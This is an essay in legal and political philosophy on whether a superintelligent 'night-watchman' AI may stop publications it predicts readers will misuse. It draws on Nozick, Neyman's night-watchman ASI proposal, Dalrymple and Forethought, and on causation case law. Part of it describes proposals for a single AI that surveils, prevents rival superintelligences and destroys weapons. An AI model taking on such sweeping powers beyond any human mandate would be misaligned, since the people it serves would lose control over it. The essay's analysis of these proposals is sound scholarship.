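# Preventive restraint of publishers by a superintelligence that predicts misuse

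## The enforcer, the publisher and the reader

Preventive restraint means limiting someone's liberty to lower the risk of a future wrong. The person restrained is usually the one likely to commit the wrong, such as an offender whom a court keeps in custody because he will probably attack again. The case is harder when the person restrained will harm nobody and the danger comes from someone else, as can happen with publishers. A newspaper or a scientist may publish true information for a good reason, and a stranger may use it to rob or kill.

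Lawyers and libertarian philosophers have usually held that the stranger's choice separates the publisher from the harm. This view rests on the intervening-agency doctrine (*novus actus interveniens*), under which a later person's free, deliberate and informed act breaks the causal chain between an earlier act and a harm. The doctrine developed when nobody could tell which readers would turn to crime. Suppose that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, polices a society and has authority only to prevent force and fraud. It can tell in advance which readers of a work will use it against others. Does the doctrine still protect the publisher, and may the superintelligence stop the work before anyone has done wrong?

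### The night watchman, human and artificial

The limits on the superintelligence come from political philosophy. A night-watchman state protects people only against force, theft, fraud and breach of contract. Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, also called it the minimal state, and argued that any larger state violates people's rights by forcing them to do things they have a right not to do. His state may not make some citizens help others or forbid an activity for the good of the person who wants to engage in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* notes that it also may not use its power to make people moral.

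Nozick also rejects giving a state the goal of minimizing rights violations, which he calls a "utilitarianism of rights". He imagines a mob killing and burning in a town, and an official who could calm it by punishing a man he knows to be innocent. Punishing the man would reduce the total number of violations, so an official with that goal ought to do it. Nozick instead treats rights as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal, including the protection of rights. A state bound by side constraints cannot silence an innocent publisher merely because doing so would mean fewer murders. It has to find something about the publisher's own act that removes her protection.

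AI alignment researcher Eric Neyman proposed in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025) that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) should take on the night watchman's duties for the whole world. He expects the years around the first superintelligence to be dangerous even if its builders can make it do what they intend. If many people have powerful AI, small groups could commit major acts of bioterrorism. If only a few have it, a country that is falling behind might start a war to avoid permanent defeat. He therefore argues that a leading power, or a coalition such as the United States and China, should build one system to keep the peace.

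The system would stop countries from invading one another, prevent genocide and large-scale bioterror, and stop anyone from building a rival superintelligence that could defeat it. Neyman adds duties that go well beyond Nozick's list, such as blocking premature claims to outer space. In his example, Russia prepares to invade Poland. The night watchman sees the preparations and tells Russia that the attack will fail. If Russia carries on, the night watchman destroys the weapons without injuring anyone. It would leave small crimes, including one-off murders, to nation-states. To detect threats, it would need what he calls "minimally intrusive surveillance", which he thinks would be easy for invasions and a little trickier for bioterrorism.

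Neyman reports that Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple were thinking about a very similar idea in 2022, under nearly the same name, but he heard of it only after writing his own version. *Boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality*, a post that collects Dalrymple's remarks, includes his August 2022 description of a "night watchman Singleton", a single dominant AI that guarantees its citizens a baseline of security and nothing else. Dalrymple said such a system should maximise the lowest score among its citizens. Each citizen's score reflects how far others have violated his or her boundaries (zero for no violation, a negative number otherwise) and any shortfall in access to basic natural resources.

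Under that scheme, silencing a publisher might give her a score of −1, while letting her publish would lead to an attack that gives one victim a score of −100. The system would silence her because the lowest score would then be −1 instead of −100, however much other readers would have benefited from the publication. Raising the lowest score is a goal in Nozick's sense, not a side constraint, so the system would never need to determine whether the publisher was answerable for the attack.

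The most recent version of the idea is *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), published by Forethought, the research organisation that Neyman was visiting when he worked out his proposal. Forethought did not endorse that proposal. *A nightwatchman on every probe* calls for a superintelligent guard in every space colony. News of a conquest might take millions of years to reach the next galaxy, so punishment would come far too late, and the guards must prevent violations instead. Punishment is similarly inadequate on Earth for a crime so large that no penalty could match it. The paper mentions dangerous knowledge once, proposing that if somebody discovers a new way of destroying the universe, every guard should receive the information and watch for attempts to use it. It does not address whether the discoverer may tell anybody else.

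Neyman sets no rule for dangerous publications either. His closest example is one of extortion, in which the United States threatens to draw pictures of Muhammad unless Muslim countries sign a deal, and the wrong there is the threat. He suggests that a body like a court could decide unclear cases, or that the system could simulate a panel of people and follow whatever agreement they would reach. A work that thousands use well and a few use to kill seems to be an unclear case, and the panel would still need some principle for deciding it.

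The enforcer is the superintelligence in this problem. It has the power of Neyman's night watchman, but its remit is closer to that of Nozick's state. It may prevent force and fraud on any scale, and it may do nothing else. Theft and burglary count as force. The enforcer can also forecast misuse, an ability Neyman does not discuss. A misuser is a reader who uses published information to commit force or fraud against others. With an aggregate forecast, the enforcer knows that some readers will be misusers but not which ones. With an individual forecast, it knows that a particular reader will be one.

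Forecasting what individuals will do probably requires knowing a good deal about their private lives. That is hard to reconcile with minimal surveillance, and with Forethought's hope that the guards will need to watch only large-scale industry and not every person. The argument below is about what would follow if the enforcer had such forecasts.

### Two publications

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the danger in *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information, or from the prospect of spreading it, because the information may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The restriction to true information matters here. A night-watchman state needs no new theory to act against a publisher who spreads falsehoods to cheat her readers, because that is fraud, but it can't use the same justification against a publisher who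 tells the truth, since she has deceived nobody.

Bostrom sorts these hazards partly by the kind of information involved. Specific data, such as the blueprint of a bomb, create a data hazard. A general idea, such as using a fission reaction to make a bomb, creates an idea hazard when a reader with the right training can act on it. Someone who points to a potent possibility that was already public creates an attention hazard. A censor can also create this hazard, since an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable.

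In the first case, someone publishes the plans of the alarm systems that banks use. Nozick mentions this example in passing while sketching a principle that would protect acts which merely make other people's crimes easier. Suppose the publisher's purpose is honest. She thinks that customers should know how well their banks guard their money, and that the banks will repair weak systems only under public pressure. The enforcer forecasts that some readers will use the plans to break in. Bostrom gives a similar example of a burglar who knows where the household keeps its money and when the owners will be back. He uses the term "enemy hazard" for the general danger that information makes an adversary stronger.

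The second publication is a scientific method. Most of its readers would use it well, to treat disease or do further research, but a few could use it to kill a great many people. The scientist publishes it for the readers who would use it well, and the enforcer forecasts an attack by one of the others. Bostrom calls this a development hazard, a risk that comes with progress in a field of knowledge rather than with an existing rivalry. He includes technologies that lend themselves to abuse by a wide range of individuals, groups or states.

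By stipulation, the publisher in both cases has no agreement with any misuser and does not want the crime to happen. She also did not steal the information or break a contract by releasing it. These stipulations exclude easier questions, such as breach of contract, which a minimal state could act against on that ground alone. The publisher has done nothing that the enforcer would ordinarily have authority to prevent, and the enforcer has only a forecast about somebody else.

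The cases differ in ways that may matter. A bank can change its alarms, and a court can order a burglar to return the money, but nobody can compensate the dead. Neyman's night watchman would leave the burglary to the police but would treat preventing the mass killing as its own job. Nozick also says he hopes largely to avoid the question whether side constraints may give way to avert "catastrophic moral horror", and the second harm is large enough to raise it. Someone could therefore accept everything he says about the alarm plans and still doubt that it applies to the scientific method.

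A hazard alone does not justify stopping a publication. Bostrom says that the best response is often to ignore the hazard, because the benefits of information may so far exceed its costs that societies still invest too little in it. He also warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests. This warning applies less to an enforcer that wants nothing for itself, but it still applies to the people who write its instructions.

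### The argument from prediction

If the enforcer is to respect side constraints, the case for stopping the publisher must be based on her connection with the harm.

1. A publisher is shielded from responsibility for a misuser's crime because the misuser freely chooses to commit it.
2. The shield depends on that choice being open or unforeseen.
3. The enforcer foresees the choice.
4. So the shield fails, and the publisher is answerable for the harm along with the misuser.
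5. Where a publisher would be answerable for force or fraud, the enforcer may stop the publication before anyone has done wrong.
6. So the enforcer may stop the publication.

The argument is appealing because of cases in which no human choice intervenes. A man who releases a dog he knows will bite is responsible for the bite and cannot blame the dog. If the enforcer can predict a reader's conduct as surely as the owner can predict the dog's, it is fair to ask why the publisher should be treated more leniently than the owner.

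The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides an ordinary right into two parts. The publisher has a liberty-right to publish if she has no duty to refrain, and a claim-right if others have an enforceable duty not to interfere with her. Steps 1 to 4 are meant to show that she had no liberty-right, because given the forecast she had a duty to hold the work back. Step 5 is meant to show that she has no claim-right either, so the enforcer may interfere.

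Some critics reject premise 1 because they think anyone who knowingly contributes to a crime is partly responsible for it, however freely the criminal acted. They may well favour restraint, but their argument for it does not depend on a superintelligence.

Most defenders of publishers attack premise 2 instead. The voluntariness version of the intervening-agency doctrine holds that a later person's free act breaks the causal chain, whether or not anyone could have foreseen it. If that is right, a forecast of misuse does not weaken the publisher's protection, provided the reader is still free. Compatibilists will say that he is, because they hold that a choice can be free and responsible even if earlier causes determined it. Incompatibilists deny that a choice determined by earlier causes can be free, so a perfect forecast is a greater problem for them, though some will answer that knowing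 what a person will do does not make him do it.

The foreseeability version protects the publisher less. It holds that the causal chain breaks only if nobody could reasonably have foreseen the later act, so its adherents come close to conceding premise 2. They can still object that premise 3 doesn't show that the shield fails, because it is the enforcer who foresees the act, and the publisher may not know of the prediction. The enforcer could remove this objection by telling her what it foresees.

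Other critics doubt premise 3. If the enforcer knows only that three readers in a hundred thousand will misuse the method, it has not foreseen any particular person's choice, and even an individual forecast can be wrong. Critics of premise 5 may accept the earlier premises but object to the timing. Some think it is unjust to act against anyone over a crime that has not yet happened. Others object to prior restraint, an order or licensing rule that stops a publication before it appears, and prefer penalties afterwards.

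A supporter of restraint could also do without the argument from prediction and deny that the enforcer has to show that the publisher is answerable. Nozick imagines that someone throws an innocent man down a well, where he will crush the person at the bottom. He suggests that different principles apply to such "innocent threats", and that the ban on force does not rule out self-defence against them. A supporter of restraint could class the publisher as an innocent threat too, but the alarm plans and the scientific method harm nobody until a reader decides to use them for harm, whereas the falling man will kill unless someone stops him.

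## When a reader's free choice breaks the causal chain

Courts in common-law countries usually decide in two steps whether somebody caused a harm. They start with factual cause, and ordinarily ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. If it would not have, they turn to legal cause (also called proximate cause) and ask whether the act is connected to the harm in a way that should make the defendant responsible.

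Suppose a burglar reads the published plans of a bank's alarm system, notices that no sensor covers the back stairs, and empties the vault. Without the plans he would have stayed at home, so the publication is a factual cause of the burglary. But it is usually not a legal cause, because of the intervening-agency doctrine.

The but-for test is known to fail when either of two acts would have been enough to cause the harm. If two newspapers print the plans on the same morning and the burglar studies both, each editor can truthfully say that the burglar would have broken in without her help. Courts reject that excuse when two people start separate fires that merge and burn down a house. Many theorists therefore ask whether an act was a necessary part of some set of conditions that were together enough to cause the harm. Either newspaper's plans were enough when combined with the burglar's greed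 and the gap in the alarm, so both publications are factual causes.

Courts cannot stop at factual causation, because events have too many factual causes. The legal philosopher Michael Moore, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, notes that timber in Scotland and Henry VIII's obesity were probably both necessary for England's defeat of the Spanish Armada. The encyclopedia's earlier entry, Tony Honoré's *Causation in the law* (2001), gives the example of a doctor who fails to prescribe an effective contraceptive. The child conceived as a result grows up to commit a murder. The murder would not have happened without the doctor's mistake, but nobody would hold the doctor responsible.

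### Where the tracing stops

H. L. A. Hart and Honoré gave the best-known account of the second step in *Causation in the Law*, first published in 1959. Lipton (1992), in *Causation Outside the Law*, summarises their thesis that when courts decide who is responsible for a harm, they rely on distinctions people already make in ordinary causal judgments.

One of these distinctions is between the normal and the abnormal. John Gardner, an Oxford legal philosopher who wrote another survey called *Causation in the Law*, illustrates it with a fire. Every fire needs oxygen, but naming oxygen as the cause explains nothing unless the room was supposed to be free of it. People who ask for a cause want to know what departed from the expected course of events. The answer depends on what they take for granted, so a physicist and a political scientist will explain the fall of the World Trade Center towers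 differently.

Moore sets out the rest of Hart and Honoré's account in three steps. A cause must at least be a factual cause. Among factual causes, only free, informed and voluntary human acts and freak conjunctions of natural events (coincidences) count as more than background conditions. Such an act or coincidence causes a harm only if no other one comes between it and the harm. Someone who traces the bank's loss backwards therefore stops at the burglar's decision, and the publication is a background condition, like the badly placed sensor.

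Moore also draws from decided cases the conditions under which a later person's act breaks the causal chain. That person must act after the defendant and make a significant difference to the harm. He must be a responsible agent, in control of his body and not acting under threat or necessity. He must also be highly culpable, which usually means that he intends the harm or is reckless about it, and any motive he has must not come from the defendant. The burglar meets every condition, since the publisher supplied the floor plan but not his desire for money. Moore's list does not require the act to be unforeseeable, although Moore notes that some courts do.

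One of Moore's examples shows that legal causation can depend on how a harm comes about. A man plants a bomb beside a prison wall to free some inmates, knowing that the explosion will almost certainly kill a guard. He lights the fuse and leaves, but it goes out. A stranger relights it because he enjoys explosions, and the guard dies. Under the standard doctrine, the man who planted the bomb did not legally cause the death, even though he foresaw it and was willing to bring it about. However, an enforcer with an individual forecast would foresee the stranger's act, which the man did not.

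Honoré argues that the tracing should stop at a choice because people need to be able to regard some outcomes as distinctively theirs. A student who passes an exam owes something to her parents, her teachers and whoever paid her grant, but if everyone whose help was necessary had an equal claim to the result, it would no longer be specially her achievement. The argument also applies to failures and crimes. If the scientist shares full responsibility for the attack that one reader commits with her method, she should presumably also share full credit for every cure that the other readers discover.

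Honoré reports two criticisms. The first is that the tests for an intervening cause are too vague to decide hard cases. The second is that even if people do explain events this way, it does not follow that they should assign responsibility the same way. The second is more damaging for the publisher, because the burglar's decision may be the best explanation of the missing money even if somebody else should also answer for the loss.

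### The prepared syringe

The House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, applied the doctrine to a very predictable act in *R v Kennedy (No 2)*. *Causing trouble* (2007), a post on a New Zealand criminal-law blog, reproduces the main passages of the judgment. In September 1996 Simon Kennedy visited a room in the hostel where he lived. Marco Bosque, who was drinking there, asked him for something to make him sleep. Kennedy told him to take care not to go to sleep permanently, prepared a dose of heroin and handed him the filled syringe. Bosque injected himself and handed back the empty syringe, and Kennedy left. Bosque then stopped breathing and died.

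A jury convicted Kennedy of manslaughter in 1997, and the judge sentenced him to five years in prison. In 2004 the CCRC, which refers possible miscarriages of justice to the appeal courts, sent the case back to the Court of Appeal. The court upheld the conviction, reasoning that if Kennedy had handed over the drug "for immediate injection", the two men could have been engaged in a single activity of administering it. It then asked the House of Lords when it is right to convict someone of manslaughter for his part in supplying a class A drug (the most strictly controlled kind) if the person who received it took it freely and voluntarily and died. The Lords' answer, quoted in the Court of Appeal's *Burgess, R. v* (2008), was "never" where that person was a fully informed and responsible adult.

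Lord Bingham began from the premise that "the criminal law generally assumes the existence of free will". He listed exceptions for the young, the vulnerable and people not fully responsible for what they do, and for cases of duress, necessity, deception and mistake. None applied to Bosque, who knew what he was doing and could have refused, so Kennedy did not cause him to inject. Lord Bingham quoted the criminal lawyer Glanville Williams, who wrote that urging someone to act may make it "very much more likely" that he will, but does not cause him to act in the way that putting a kettle on the stove causes the water to boil. Lord Bingham called the principle "fundamental and not controversial".

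Foreseeability played no part in the decision. Kennedy could hardly have doubted that Bosque would inject himself with the loaded syringe he had asked for, and the warning suggests that Kennedy had the danger of death in mind. If a foreseeable choice left the causal chain intact, Kennedy should have lost. The Lords also overruled *R v Rogers*, in which the defendant had held a belt tight around another man's arm while the man injected himself. Rogers watched the injection, so he had about as much foresight as anyone could have. *Kennedy* is therefore strong authority for the voluntariness version of the doctrine, at least in English criminal law.

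Lord Bingham accepted a limit to this protection. If two people acted together to administer an injection, the survivor could be guilty. The Court of Appeal later thought that a jury might have convicted a man on that basis because he had found the vein and laid the needle against the skin, even if the other man pressed the plunger. A publisher who has no agreement with her readers and never meets them is far from acting jointly with them.

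A more important difference is that Bosque risked his own life, whereas the bank and the victims of an attack did not agree to any risk. Part of *Kennedy*'s appeal surely comes from the idea that adults may risk their own safety, which doesn't help the publisher. But the rule itself is broader. The judgment approves a sentence from Hart and Honoré about a second person who deliberately exploits a situation created by the first, and that description covers a burglar who uses the plans.

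A helper can be guilty as an accomplice even when the criminal's free choice breaks the causal chain. Williams argued that lawyers had to develop the law on accomplices because that free choice kept them from treating a helper as the cause of the crime. Kennedy could not be an accomplice because Bosque broke no law by injecting himself, but the burglar does commit an offence. Whether a publisher can be an accomplice to a burglary that she expects but does not want depends on what an accomplice must know or intend. A forecast could make a difference by giving her the knowledge.

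### Readers who do not choose

The doctrine applies only to free and informed choices. Lawyers use the term "innocent agent" for someone who does the harmful act without making such a choice, and his act does not break the causal chain. Gardner imagines a government department that takes young offenders on a seaside outing, where they vandalise some yachts. A criminal court would hold the department directly responsible for the damage only if it had made them innocent agents, for example by drugging or hypnotising them, or by deceiving them into thinking the yachts were supposed to be vandalised.

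Gardner likens an innocent agent to a spring-gun, a trap that fires when an intruder sets it off. The person who set the trap has killed the intruder directly, even if the mechanism leaves something to chance, like a revolver with one bullet and six chambers. The voluntariness version is therefore not a rule about low probabilities, since a one-in-six chance of death does not break the causal chain, while under *Kennedy* a free choice breaks it even if everybody knew what the choice would be.

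The kind of reader the enforcer has foreseen therefore matters. If a nine-year-old copies the scientist's method at home and poisons his family, he has not made the kind of choice that would separate the scientist from the deaths. The same is true of a severely deluded reader. But if a terrorist tricks a laboratory into carrying out the method, the laboratory's staff are his innocent agents, and his own free choice still stands between the scientist and the victims.

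An unbroken causal chain would not by itself make the scientist liable for the child's act. Honoré points out that a person who causes harm is not legally responsible unless the law also classes her conduct as unlawful or as a source of liability. Publishing a sound method with proper warnings may be neither. A child's accident may also not count as force or fraud, which would be a further difficulty for the enforcer.

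### Choices as ordinary links

Moore (2007) does not believe that a human choice can break a chain of causes. One reason given for denying that accomplices cause the crimes they assist is that the criminal's act is an intervening cause. Moore counts this among the bad reasons in *Causing, Aiding, and the Superfluity of Accomplice Liability*. Gardner (2008) reconstructs Moore's argument in *Moore on Complicity and Causality* to answer it.

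According to Gardner, Moore holds that causation passes from one link to the next. If the plans caused the burglar to decide on the break-in, and the decision caused the bank's loss, then the plans caused the loss. The decision could interrupt this sequence only if it had no cause, or were at least partly exempt from causal laws. Moore thinks only someone desperate to save the doctrine would believe this, and he finds no such break in anything the sciences study. He accepts that one cause may contribute more than another, so the publisher's contribution may be much smaller than the burglar's, but it is of the same kind.

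Gardner agrees that choices have causes, but he denies that everyone who contributes causally to a result causes it. A person may instead occasion the result, facilitate it or induce somebody else to bring it about, and he regards these as different ways of contributing. We don't learn of these differences from the natural sciences, because planets, proteins and brains do not act for reasons. The publisher's contribution to the burglary is indirect because she contributes through the act of someone who has his own reasons, whether or not earlier events determined what he would do.

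I find this a good answer to the charge that the doctrine needs uncaused choices, but it helps the publisher less than she wants. Gardner also argues that accomplices commit wrongs by contributing to a result indirectly, so a person can still have to answer for an indirect contribution. We would need a further reason to think the publisher's contribution should count for less, or for nothing.

Moore's theory is also less harsh on publishers than it may look. Moore describes a view of justice on which people who culpably cause harm deserve punishment and owe compensation. An honest publisher could be a cause of the burglary in his sense and still be blameless. His objection removes one ground for protecting her, but the enforcer would still have to show that she did something wrong.

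### Who bears the risk of the burglar

Even someone who thinks choices are special may wonder why a second cause should cancel the first, an objection Gardner takes from the legal theorist Alan Brudner. The publisher's contribution stays the same when an investigator adds the burglar to the account. Nozick similarly denies that responsibility is like a bucket, with less left for one person once another has taken a share. Courts often reason the same way. If several people each contribute substantially to an injury, the usual common-law rule makes each of them liable for all the damages.

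Hart and Honoré reply that we stop looking for earlier causes once we find a new and independent one. Gardner thinks the word "independent" assumes what they need to prove. In his example, a man stabs someone who would have survived if the ambulance had reached the hospital, but a bridge collapses under it and the victim drowns. The collapse had nothing to do with the stabbing, except that the stabbing put the victim on the bridge. Likewise, the burglar had no connection to the publisher except that he used her plans to get into the bank.

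Gardner's own solution combines causation with a different basis for responsibility. The law sometimes makes a person bear the risk of harm that someone or something else causes. Employers answer for wrongs that their employees commit at work, and Honoré gives the bite of a dangerous dog as another example. This affects the comparison between the reader and a dog that the owner knows will bite. The owner may be liable for releasing the dog, but he may also be liable simply because the law puts the risk of dangerous animals on their keepers. No comparable rule makes people bear the risk of what adult strangers do after reading their work.

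On Gardner's hybrid view, a causal chain must still connect the defendant with the harm, but courts sometimes decide how far along the chain her responsibility extends by asking which risks she ought to bear. For example, if a stabbing victim receives very bad medical treatment, courts are fairly reluctant to say that the treatment broke the chain. But if a police officer comes to investigate a burglary and steals the householder's wallet, they are likely to say that the theft broke it. Gardner argues that people bear more of the risk of what they give others a reason to do than of what they merely give them an opportunity to do. The wound gives a surgeon a reason to operate, while the burglary gives a dishonest officer only an opportunity to steal. Gardner accepts that this distinction is not a causal one.

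Gardner's distinction favours the publisher of the alarm plans, because she gives the burglar only an opportunity, while she gives the bank and its customers reasons to act. If the customers read that the vault is badly guarded and all withdraw their money at once, the distinction suggests that she bears more of the risk of that bank run than of the burglary. But a bank run involves neither force nor fraud, so the enforcer could do nothing about it.

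I think the distinction between giving readers an opportunity to do harm and giving them a reason survives, though a critic could object that a very good opportunity is itself a reason. Someone who already wants to steal may now have a reason to choose one bank over another, and a would-be mass murderer has a reason to study biology. But these readers already have the harmful purpose, and the publication affects only how they pursue it. The distinction would be harder to defend for a publisher who dwelt on how many people the method could kill and how easily the killer would escape, since she might put the idea into a reader's head.

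Gardner's account also answers Brudner, because it recognizes the publisher's contribution and explains why she need not answer for everything that follows from it. But her protection then depends on the reasons for allocating risks, which can change. Moore describes an American rule under which a railway whose sparks burned down a town paid only for the house or houses the sparks ignited directly. Courts defended the rule as a way to protect a young industry from ruinous claims. An enforcer bound by side constraints could not shift a risk onto the publisher, or away from her, merely because society would gain.

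### What a forecast could change

A forecast would be most useful for settling questions of factual cause. In one American case that Moore discusses, a sailor drowned when there was no life preserver at hand. To decide whether its absence caused his death, the court had to guess whether anyone would have thought to use one, and would have thrown it far enough and in time. An enforcer that could predict what would happen with and without publication of the alarm plans would not have to guess. Some publishers would benefit, because the forecast would show that the burglar would have broken in without the plans. In the other cases, it would prove that publication was a factual cause of the burglary, which the intervening-agency doctrine already assumes.

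On *Kennedy*'s reasoning, predicting a person's free choice does not change who legally caused the resulting harm, and neither does making the harm more likely. Honoré imagines a man who wrongfully blocks a path, so that a walker has to take a more dangerous route beside a canal. If she falls in, he has caused her injury. If a passer-by throws her in, most people would attribute the injury to the passer-by, even though the obstruction made that more likely too.

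Other parts of Hart and Honoré's account are less secure. An event can be abnormal because it is rare or because it departs from a legal or moral norm. If the enforcer reports that an alarm plan always attracts burglars, a burglary is no longer statistically abnormal, and a court that relied on its rarity would have to change its mind. But the burglar's act is still abnormal in that it departs from a legal norm, because burglary is a crime however many people commit it.

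Adequate causation, which German civil courts long followed, is the theory of causation most sensitive to prediction. It treats an act as a cause only if the act significantly raised the objective probability of the harm. Suppose someone wrongfully delays a passenger, who catches a later aeroplane and dies when it crashes. On the information available at the time, the delay hardly changed her chance of dying in a crash, so it was not an adequate cause. But if the calculation includes what a superintelligence knew about the later flight, the delay raised her chance of death enormously. Honoré says that deciding which information to include is inevitably a matter of policy. The enforcer's forecasts would therefore turn many publications into adequate causes only if lawmakers decided to count those forecasts, including ones the publisher had never heard of.

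Moore treats the reader's choice as an ordinary link in the causal chain, and predicting that choice doesn't change the chain. But the forecast can change the publisher's state of mind. Once the enforcer tells her which reader will attack, she can no longer say that she took a general risk in good faith, and anyone who thinks she may still publish will have to defend a decision to publish with that knowledge.

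Gardner's account leaves room for a forecast to affect who bears the risk. If the enforcer knows which customer will rob the bank and when, it can post a guard, and it is hard to see why the publisher should bear a risk that the enforcer could remove so easily. If the forecast is only aggregate, the enforcer has no particular person to watch, and the publisher may then be the only identifiable person whose conduct would change the outcome. Some courts have already made negligence defendants bear the risk of a stranger's crime because the defendants should have foreseen it.

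## When foreseeing the misuse makes the publisher answerable

A landlord who leaves a building's street door unlocked in an area with many burglars may have to compensate a tenant whose flat is then burgled. The burglar's free choice would excuse the landlord under the voluntariness version of the intervening-agency doctrine, but not under the foreseeability version, because burglary is the foreseeable risk that locking the door guards against. A forecast of misuse therefore weakens a publisher's defence most under the foreseeability version.

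The best-known American statement is in the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of the common law that the American Law Institute issued in 1965 and that courts may adopt. The Illinois Appellate Court's *Williams v. Wiewel* (1976) quotes the two relevant sections. Under section 448, if someone's negligence merely gives another person the opportunity to commit a crime, the crime is ordinarily a superseding cause and the negligent person is not liable for it, unless she "realized or should have realized the likelihood" that the opportunity would arise and that someone might take it. Under section 449, if the likelihood of the other person's act is "the hazard or one of the hazards which makes the actor negligent", that act gives her no defence, even if it is a crime, because otherwise people required to guard against theft would be excused whenever a theft occurred.

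In the Illinois case, a tavern owner who had suffered four burglaries one night saw two men break in. He fetched a neighbour with a shotgun and posted him behind a tree at the back. When two sheriff's deputies arrived, the owner did not mention the neighbour, who shot one of them. The owner argued that he could not have foreseen the shot and that the neighbour had acted independently. The Illinois Appellate Court upheld a $12,500 verdict against the owner because he had asked the neighbour to come armed and told him where to stand.

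Both sections apply only to someone who was already negligent. They determine how far her liability extends, and neither makes it negligent to publish something true and useful. Whether publishing is negligent depends on how the danger compares with the good the work does and with the burden of reducing the danger. For example, the publisher of the alarm plans could send the banks a copy a month in advance, and a court might well find her careless if she didn't. Liability under Section 448 also depends on what the publisher herself realized or should have realized, and nobody can expect her to match a superintelligence's forecasts unaided.

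### The boys on the island

The leading English case resembles the seaside outing that Gardner imagines. In 1962 three officers took a party of young offenders to Brownsea Island in Poole Harbour. The owners of a yacht moored nearby alleged that the officers went to bed and left the boys unsupervised. Seven of the boys boarded another yacht to escape, then hit and damaged the owners' yacht. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co* (1970), a majority of the House of Lords held that the owners could sue the government for the officers' carelessness.

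The Home Office argued that nobody should answer for the wrongs of other people who are responsible for their own acts. Lord Reid disagreed, holding that a later person's act leaves the causal chain intact if it was "very likely" to happen, though a mere foreseeable possibility is not enough. The boys' act met this test because boys who want to escape from an island will probably take a boat. The same court later ignored foreseeability in *R v Kennedy*, but that was a manslaughter prosecution, and the yacht owners sought only compensation.

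An aggregate forecast can be enough on Lord Reid's test, because nobody needed to know which boy would steer the yacht. If each of 100,000 readers independently has a negligible chance of misusing the scientist's method, say three in 100,000, the chance that at least one will misuse it is about 95%. The same is probably true of any widely read chemistry textbook. If "very likely" refers to misuse by some reader, the foreseeability version leaves hardly any popular technical work protected.

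*Dorset Yacht* does not make a publisher answerable merely because she foresees misuse. The officers in that case had legal custody of the boys and a duty to control them, whereas a publisher has no custody of her readers or power over them. Lord Diplock also limited the duty to people with property near the place of detention that the boys were likely to steal or damage while escaping. A publisher of bank alarm plans comes closer to meeting that condition than a scientist who publishes a method, because she knows which banks she is exposing, while the scientist's victims could be anybody.

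Even a publisher who is liable under this test has only been negligent. An ordinary court could make her pay damages, but the enforcer may prevent only force and fraud, and it would need a further argument to treat negligence as either. A rule that makes her a party to the reader's crime is therefore more useful to the enforcer than negligence.

### A publisher who conceded everything

Courts have rarely held publishers responsible for what their audiences do. *A Triple Homicide, a Book Publisher, and the First Amendment* (Hauprich, 1999) surveys suits against television networks, record companies, the makers of the game Dungeons & Dragons and the publisher of an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The court ruled for the defendant before trial in the vast majority of these suits. Some judges relied on freedom of speech, and others found that the defendant had breached no duty to the plaintiff.

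The Fourth Circuit reached the opposite result in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.* (1997). In January 1992, James Perry bought a manual for contract killers from Paladin by mail order. In March 1993 he murdered a woman, her disabled eight-year-old son and the boy's nurse. The boy's father had hired Perry and stood to receive $2 million held in trust for the boy. Perry had followed many of the manual's instructions, and the victims' relatives sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders.

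Paladin wanted a ruling that the First Amendment protected it whatever its state of mind. For that motion only, it conceded that it had aimed its marketing at criminals and would-be criminals, and that it knew and intended that they would use the manual to plan and carry out murders for hire. The trial judge ruled for Paladin, but the appeal court reversed the decision. According to IRIS Merlin, a European database of media law, the court held that free speech is no defence to civil liability for a defendant whose specific purpose is to assist and encourage crime. It made no difference that Paladin had written for a mass audience. The conclusion of *Rice v Paladin Enterprises* describes the manual as so narrowly focused that it was in effect aimed only at criminals, even if Paladin would sell it "to all comers".

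Paladin's publisher said the book was for fantasy and entertainment, but no jury decided what the company had intended, because it settled. The Los Angeles Times' *Publisher of 'Hit Man' Manual Agrees to Settle Suit Over Triple Slaying* reported the settlement in 1999. By then Paladin had sold at least 13,000 copies, and almost none of the buyers can have become contract killers. Paladin's purpose counted against it, even though a forecast of misuse across all its buyers would have shown very few misusers.

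Paladin conceded both knowledge and intent, so the case does not settle whether knowledge alone would have been enough. An enforcer that tells the scientist what a reader will do gives her knowledge but not intent.

### The unknown crowd and the known bomber

When Congress legislated on bomb-making instructions, it had to decide how much weight to give knowledge without intent. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) recounts that within hours of the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, someone had posted a recipe for a similar bomb on the internet. The Senate then approved a measure against anyone who distributes information about making explosives and "intends or knows" that it will be used for a crime. That wording would have covered a publisher who knew only from an aggregate forecast that some readers would misuse the information, even if she intended no harm.

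Negotiators from the two houses dropped the measure in favour of a Justice Department study. Congress eventually passed a different version, 18 U.S.C. 842(p), which covers information about explosives, other destructive devices and weapons of mass destruction. Someone who distributes such information to the public commits an offence only if she intends a federal crime of violence to result, but if she gives it to a particular person, it is enough that she knows he intends to use it for such a crime. Either offence carries up to 20 years in prison.

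Congress made this choice after the Justice Department had reported that bomb manuals were readily available and that criminals had used them and would keep doing so. This general knowledge does not make a publisher guilty under the statute.

A forecast that a particular person will misuse her method brings the scientist closer to an offence, if the statute covers that kind of method. If she emails it to a man she knows is planning an attack, she commits a crime, even if she regrets his plan. If she publishes it in a journal he subscribes to, a prosecutor could argue that she has distributed it to him, and she could answer that she has distributed it to everyone. Cancelling his subscription would not stop him from reading the journal in a library.

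The statute also requires the scientist to know that the recipient "intends" to use the information for violence, which is different from knowing that he will form that intention later. Suppose the enforcer predicts that a contented graduate student will read the method this year, lose his job next year and attack his colleagues the year after. Even if the prediction is correct, he has no such intention when he receives the journal, so there is none for the scientist to know about.

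### Customers who will do wrong

Large companies can already predict misuse well in aggregate, because with enough customers, some are practically certain to be criminals. In recent years the US Supreme Court has repeatedly refused to treat that knowledge as participation in the crimes.

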